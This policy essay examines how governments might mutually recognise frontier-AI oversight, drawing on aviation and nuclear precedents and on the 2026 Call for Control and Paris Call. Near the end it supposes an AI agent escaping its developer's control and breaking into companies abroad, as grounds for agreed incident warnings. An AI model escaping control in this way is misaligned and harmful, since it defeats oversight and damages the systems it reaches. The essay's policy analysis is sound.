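Frequent changes burden developers, who need time to adapt, and regulators, who have to repeat the benchmarking. It would help to separate the numbers that go out of date quickly, such as token limits and compute triggers, from the duties that developers must plan for. A technical committee could change the numbers under ICAO's rule that a change takes effect unless most governments object. Ministers would have to approve new duties.

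Regulators should also decide in advance what happens if they miss a revision date. If the old threshold stays in force, anyone who benefits from a weak one has a reason to delay. If recognition lapses instead, developers face duplicate tests and will press for an agreement. The 2017 annex on medicines had a deadline of this kind, which the FDA only just met. The danger of letting recognition lapse is that a government can end it by refusing to agree to a revision.

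An AI regulator should be able to suspend recognition before an accident happens. It could stop recognising a foreign laboratory's results if a repeat test found a dangerous ability that the laboratory had missed, or a country's incident reports if the country had failed to pass one on. Existing approvals could normally stay in force while the regulator stopped accepting new ones, as the FAA did with Mexican routes. If the fault affected models already in use, the regulator would also need the power to act against those models.

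A government might also suspend recognition just to protect its own companies. The agreement could make this harder by requiring the government to publish its reasons within 15 days, and by ending the suspension after six months unless other regulators' experts had confirmed the fault. In a real emergency, the government could still use its own law to restrict the model.

### What the current proposals contain

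Several proposals for frontier AI would supply one or more of these steps.

| Proposal | Who supports or signed it | Minimum content | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (2023) | Twelve researchers; no government has signed | Countries must meet common oversight standards | The standards |
| Technology stability board | Canada is promoting it; nobody has signed | None yet, though Canada wants models tested before release | Members, powers and standards |
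| Call for Control (September 2026) | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | Tests before release and independent evaluation | Capability thresholds, and what follows a bad result |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six governments on the Canadian list, ten companies and four civil society groups | Disclosure of known risks and a way to shut models down | Limits, deadlines and enforcement |
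| UK–Canada partnership | The two governments | Cooperation between their AI safety institutes | Any common threshold |

**Certifying countries.** *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the proposal closest to the aviation model. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies or models. Each country's regulator would oversee its developers, and the organisation would check whether that oversight met the international standards. Countries that lacked the staff to monitor companies could ask the organisation to do it.

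The proposal has an unusually strong means of enforcement. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. To be certified, a country might have to write these bans into its own law. Governments normally have to act together to punish a country that breaks the rules, but here the punishment would apply automatically unless they acted together to prevent it.

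A ban that wide would be hard to enforce. If an engineer in a certified country used an uncertified model to design one part of a car, a customs officer could not tell by looking at the car. The bans also depend on the certified countries together having more to offer than the countries outside. If the United States stayed out, the members would lose access to most of the leading models, and many would probably rather leave the scheme.

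Control over chips might provide better leverage. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests allowing only countries with a certified system for regulating frontier AI to import advanced chips. Many steps in making these chips depend on only one to three companies, so there are few suppliers to control. But this too would need American support, since it builds on existing export controls. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for huge concentrations of chips.

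Trager and colleagues recommend settling the organisation's structure within six months of a summit and agreeing the content of the minimum later, through continued talks. The WENRA regulators wrote the levels first and relied on an informal association. That order seems better for AI, because an organisation without standards would have nothing to certify.

**The Call for Control.** According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the signatories' proposed institution to the IAEA. Trager and colleagues prefer to leave contact with developers to national regulators, partly because countries with leading laboratories would worry that an international body might spread their secrets.

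The statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland calls for companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing". A company can promise to test its models, but only a government can make testing mandatory, and the statement doesn't call for such a law. It also calls for evaluators to have "sufficient access", which could mean anything from an ordinary account to the model's weights. The signatories could make the statement much more useful by agreeing on a single reference level of access.

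Official accounts differ on who signed the Paris Call. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the host's version of the text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and notes that others may still join. The Dutch government's copy on Government.nl also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

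The Dutch list is almost certainly wrong about Japan, whose government declined to join, as ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* names eight countries whose leaders took part in the talks, and they are the same as the Dutch list without France, the host. The Dutch government may therefore have listed participants as signatories. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the call, but it doesn't mention a signature. Six is a safer count of signatories than nine.

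The wording also differs, in that the French text includes "verification" among the areas that need immediate results and the Canadian version omits it. The difference changes no obligation, but a regulator needs verification above all before it relies on a foreign approval.

The ten companies on the Canadian list include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta or xAI. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The promise on internal use goes further than many laws, but developers don't have to show that the shutdown works or how long it takes.

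The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This wording could support mutual recognition, because a national authority could recognise a standard that another country wrote, and companies would already have promised to follow it. The promise doesn't require anything of companies if the authorities have neither set nor recognised a standard.

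*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Governments promised shared risk thresholds in Seoul in 2024 and still have none, which supports his view. The Paris Call could still help with benchmarking, because its signatories agreed to create a public repository for their non-sensitive findings.

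In September 2026 Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The Financial Stability Board monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Its members commit to reviewing one another, but it has no binding powers over them. In Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described a body that would evaluate models before release.

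Reviewing regulators is a different job from testing AI models. The financial board doesn't inspect individual banks. A board that reviewed regulators could organise the benchmarking and peer review with a small staff, and would be much quicker to create than one that tested models, which would need laboratories, access to unreleased models and a way to protect companies' secrets. According to Global News (2026), Solomon called a board urgent on 3 December but would not tell reporters whether it was certain to go ahead.

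In the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, ministers said they intend to advance collaboration, including between the two countries' AI safety institutes. This is a good basis for interoperable standards, because the institutes also work together in the international network's joint tests. But the partnership sets no limit that models must stay within, and doesn't oblige either country to accept the other's test results.

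Britain also hopes to agree a wider "Manchester Compact" on AI when it leads the G20 in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would have four guardrails. One is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. Another begins with AI doing "what we want", which is a good aim but far too vague for a reference level. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help those without a testing laboratory.

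### Objections to a common minimum

The most powerful opponent is the American government. On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

This position has a serious argument behind it. Most of the leading developers are American, so an international body would mainly constrain American companies, while the governments voting on its rules would bear little of the burden. Americans could not vote its officials out of office. Some members might also use inspections to learn how the best models work, a danger that Trager and colleagues also take seriously.

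The argument is much stronger against an international inspectorate than against mutual recognition. The United States belongs to ICAO, but the FAA still decides which aircraft may fly in American airspace. A recognition agreement could leave the American government the same freedom and would spare American companies from repeating tests abroad. The administration has not ruled out talking, either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris talks, and the administration showed with the White House Accord that it will at least make political promises about AI risks.

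**Different attitudes to risk.** Japan shares the aim of the Paris Call but has not signed it. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the meeting that there are several ways to make frontier AI safe, including different approaches to oversight, and that governments should discuss how to combine safety with innovation. Her chief cabinet secretary added that it was too early to favour one approach.

WENRA designed its grade B for disagreements like this. If Japan could show that a different form of oversight protects people equally well, its regulators would not have to copy the European rule. But the grade covers only differences in method. If one government accepts ten times as much risk as another, its rule does not protect people equally well, and the stricter country should keep its own requirement on that point, as the Chicago Convention allows when a foreign certificate falls below the minimum.

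**Capture by large developers.** The companies with the most testing experience have the most influence over how regulators define a good test. They may favour rules that suit their own models or that smaller competitors can't afford. After Anthropic's chief executive asked the American government to loosen antitrust rules so that companies could work together on safety, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to "a few companies in Silicon Valley setting the bar" (CityNews, *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world*, 2026). The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, similarly complained that calls to slow down come from the leaders and would keep them in first place.

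Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with those companies, but that doesn't make his warning wrong. Governments can also have a stake. Global News reports that Canada is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, so Canadian officials could one day help write a threshold that affects the value of that investment.

Regulators can't practically set the minimum without the companies, which know most about their own models. Companies could give evidence in public and comment on drafts, while only governments voted on the minimum. Officials could be required to declare any stake their government holds in a developer. Trager and colleagues would also give seats on the board to technical and civil society groups, and to countries without frontier developers. Before adopting each draft, regulators could test it on a small developer to see how much of the cost comes from paperwork that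 doesn't improve safety.

### Where to begin

Trager and colleagues recommend considering an agreement among a small group of governments first. A small group can agree sooner, and its agreement may persuade others to negotiate, since outsiders will have to deal with rules they did not help write. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has named Canada and Britain as like-minded partners for work on model evaluation, verification and early warning.

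The signatures on the two 2026 statements are a poor guide to who should be in that group. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. But the European Commission supervises the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, so Finland and the Netherlands can't decide on their own to accept a foreign check in place of a European one. France, which hosted the Paris talks, can't either. The Commission's president signed the Call for Control, but the EU had no official representative at the Paris talks.

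Each member of a group of the EU, Britain, Canada and perhaps Japan or Singapore would have the necessary legal powers or testing experience, though not every member would have both. The group's largest weakness is that most frontier models would come from outside it. Its members could still compare California's law with the agreed minimum, accept the parts that met it, and make access to their markets depend on meeting the rest of the minimum. They would have little influence over a model that an American or Chinese company used only internally.

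The United States and China could begin with dangers that rules and guidance in both countries already mention, such as AI help with weapons and the loss of human control over a model. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs considers mutual risk reduction a pragmatic starting point for the great powers. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that senior US and Chinese officials met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety.

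Neither government is likely to accept the other's test results soon, because each would suspect the other of hiding what its best models can do. They could more easily agree to warn each other when an AI agent escapes its developer's control and reaches computers in the other country. The agreement would need to define an escape, set a deadline for the warning and name an office to receive it, but neither side would have to reveal how its models work.

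The smaller group could adopt the same definition of an incident from the start. Otherwise, an AI agent that escaped in California and broke into companies in Shanghai and Rotterdam might count as an incident under one agreement but not the other.
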